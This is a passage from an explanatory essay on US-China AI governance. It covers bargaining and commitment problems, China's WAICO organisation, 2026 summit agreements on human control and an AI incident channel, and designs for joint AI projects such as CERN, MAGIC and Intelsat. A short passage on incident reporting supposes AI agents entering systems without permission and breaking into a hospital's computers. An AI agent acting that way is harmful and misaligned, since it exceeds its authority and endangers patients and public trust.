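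Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning and Beijing thinks it has 40 percent. If each values control in proportion to its share and expects no losses from conflict, together they would demand 130 percent of the control. If each instead values control by the square root of its share, Washington would settle for 81 percent and Beijing for 16, which adds up to 97, so a deal is just possible. If each government let the other test its models, their estimates might move closer, though neither will want to reveal its weaknesses.

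The example also assumes that control is already divided into shares. Governments would have to create the shares, for example by giving each other vetoes over very large training runs and leaving ordinary uses of AI to national law.

### Promises that a stronger country can break

James Fearon, who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, wrote the best-known account of why governments fight when both would prefer a deal, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which a rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more but cannot bind itself to keep that promise.

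Suppose again that values are proportional and a contest destroys a tenth of the prize. China's chance of winning is 25 percent today, and both governments expect it to rise to 40 percent in ten years. Even if China promised to accept 25 percent forever, in ten years it could threaten a contest and get about 40 percent, leaving the United States with about 60. A contest today is worth 67.5 percent to the United States, so it would prefer to fight now if it cares mainly about the long run. The problem arises when the expected shift is larger than the cost of fighting. If China's chance were going to rise only to 30 percent, the United States would expect to keep about 70 percent and would leave things alone.

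If China is going to gain power, because it already has the factories and will get its own lithography machines in the 2030s, then the United States is the one that fears the future. Washington then has a reason to use its advantage in chips while it lasts and to distrust any treaty that China might later outgrow.

If AI widens the American lead, China is the one that has to fear a broken promise. An American president could promise in 2027 to share AI's benefits with China and leave its government alone. But if the United States then got far ahead, a later president could break the promise with few consequences. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after making it, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. China would have a reason to act before the gap grew, perhaps by sabotaging American laboratories or cutting off supplies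 of minerals.

The two governments may disagree about which forecast is right. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both governments expect to be stronger later, they will want to put off a settlement. It would be much more dangerous if both feared decline, because each might then want to strike early.

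One remedy is to keep agreements short and renew them, so that neither country has to trust a distant promise. The two countries already do this in trade, where their truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China has also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that this suspension was set to expire in late November 2026. Chip licences work in a similar way because Washington can withdraw them. They can reward good behaviour from month to month, but a promise of chips in 2035 is worth very little.

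For any longer agreement, each side needs to be able to detect the other's violations and respond before the violator benefits. Methods for confirming that a country isn't training a forbidden model are still immature. Reliable methods would be useful even without a treaty, because a country that won the race would still need to know whether the loser had stopped.

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each thought the other might get what it wanted and then not do its part. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

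### China's plan and its new organisation

Chinese proposals so far ask for much less than this. In July 2025 the Chinese government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls for shared digital infrastructure, open-source development, help for poorer countries, common technical standards, and a safety framework with risk assessments and testing. The plan gives the United Nations the main role and sets no limit on how large or capable a model may be.

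Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards. The members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam. India's World notes that no Western country is among the founders and that none is likely to join. WAICO has so far been less successful as a rival to Western institutions than China's development bank, which attracted several Western allies.

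A Chinese government-linked centre, cited by SESEC, estimates that the organisation's 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though their share of population is about 40 percent according to national figures. A Council makes the organisation's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. China would have less than 3 percent of the votes if each member had one, but about 43 percent if votes were allocated by population. Its influence will probably be larger than an equal vote suggests, because it hosts the headquarters and has far better AI models than most other members.

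Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presents the organisation as an answer to the needs of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The best argument for WAICO is that its members have little say over the models American companies build, and many want training, cheap models and computing capacity more than rules about superintelligence. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at UN talks that month, China presented its cheap open models as a public good, while the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

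Helping poor countries use Chinese technology can also make them depend on it. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be pluralism or the spread of Chinese standards. Open models create less dependence than training programmes, cloud services and technical standards, which are harder to replace.

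India's World describes a mandate for WAICO that covers capacity-building, technical standards, interoperability, open-source work and coordination with the UN. None of these would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposes a much stronger organisation of the same name, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Even that version could do little to constrain the most capable laboratories unless the United States joined.

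### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two countries with the most advanced AI have dealt with its dangers mainly in talks with each other. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before. Both governments gave up little by promising this, since neither had much reason to give that decision to a machine, but that also makes the promise easier to keep.

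Xi put AI first among the subjects for discussion when he visited Washington in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". In the Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*, Xi accepts that the two countries compete, but he compares healthy competition to a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, not a wrestling match.

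The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report.

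Experts interviewed by VOA suggested which AI incidents the two governments might report to each other. Paul Triolo would expect a notification when an AI agent gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents and then agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of anything that affects nuclear command systems.

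Such a channel could help with an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. But a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the warning would need to include technical evidence that Chinese experts could check.

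The American side wanted the dialogue to go further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His government tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

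Accounts differ on what they agreed there. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says both leaders accepted that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. That would extend the nuclear promise of 2024 to conventional war, where armies have much stronger reasons to automate. But the Chinese wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is only that the two countries should keep AI under human control in general. The evidence for a military agreement is therefore Bessent's account, which doesn't define a major action or specify whether a human who approves a machine's list of targets in seconds counts as involved.

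Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a limit on what his country's companies may build.

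### Designs for a shared AI project

Under some proposals, governments would build advanced AI together. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each CERN member has one vote and pays in proportion to its national income. An AI project that copied CERN directly would put the computers in one shared centre and give China one vote, the same as Portugal.

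ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that the United States and China can share a project. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost, and the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea pay about 9 percent each. All of them get the resulting technology. But ITER is many years late, and an AI project that slow would have little effect if companies outside it could go faster.

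In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium called MAGIC that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, so the consortium would hold all the compute used for it. Members would share the benefits equitably, which does not settle how they would divide the votes. The consortium would end the race between countries, but whoever controlled it would control advanced AI, so the voting rule would matter more than in other designs.

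William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that Intelsat could be a model for an AI project led by the United States. Intelsat was an international organisation that ran communications satellites, and its members' votes depended on their investment. The United States began with 61 percent of the vote in 1964. An agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's vote at 40 percent, and the American share fell as other countries used the satellites more. The United States therefore gave up control under rules it had accepted, which is encouraging for the commitment problem. But advanced AI, unlike Intelsat's satellites, might help its owner overpower the other members.

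The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system, and China joined only in 1977. An AI project modeled on Intelsat would start with most of its compute in the United States and without China as a member. China would probably build its own AI, so the project would need to give China a good reason to join before China caught up.

A project that included China from the start would have to choose between voting rules with wildly different results. This is how votes would divide if the members were the United States, China and the 27 EU countries:

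| Votes in proportion to | United States | China | EU countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per country | 3% | 3% | 93% |
| Population | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| Large AI clusters, 2025 | 79% | 16% | 5% |

Each of the three could run the project under a different voting rule, and each would reject the rules that favor the others. Negotiators could combine the rules. Many EU laws require the support of 55 percent of member countries with 65 percent of the population. An AI project could similarly require approval from a majority of members, including both the United States and China, before a very large training run.

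Mutual vetoes work only if nobody can do the same training elsewhere. If the United States could block a joint run and then do the training alone in Texas, a Chinese veto would be worthless. The division of compute therefore matters more than the division of votes. The project could give the veto some force by dividing its chips between American and Chinese sites and designing the system so that neither half could train a frontier model alone. That would be slow and expensive, and either government could still seize the chips on its territory and use them for many other things, including smaller models for its army.

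### How binding rules might start

Foreign-policy experts expect little of this to happen soon. In Brandt and Segal's survey, more than 80 percent of respondents expected AI governance to be weakly coordinated in 2035, with a median score of 29 out of 100. More than 70 percent thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent, while 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. Respondents most often chose a deal between Washington and Beijing as the route to binding rules, though few respondents were in East Asia.

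Starting with an agreement between only China and the United States would suit China well, because it would have half the say. Its fair share is 15 to 20 percent, and it has 6 percent of the votes in the IMF. But the agreement would leave out nearly four-fifths of humanity, which fits badly with Beijing's principle that all states are equal. The EU, which already has its own rules for AI developers, would at best be asked to sign later.

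The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 started in much this way. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than a hundred countries later joined. China, which was about a year away from its first bomb, refused. Its leaders saw the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. A country close to building advanced AI in the 2030s might see rules that Washington and Beijing had written for themselves the same way.
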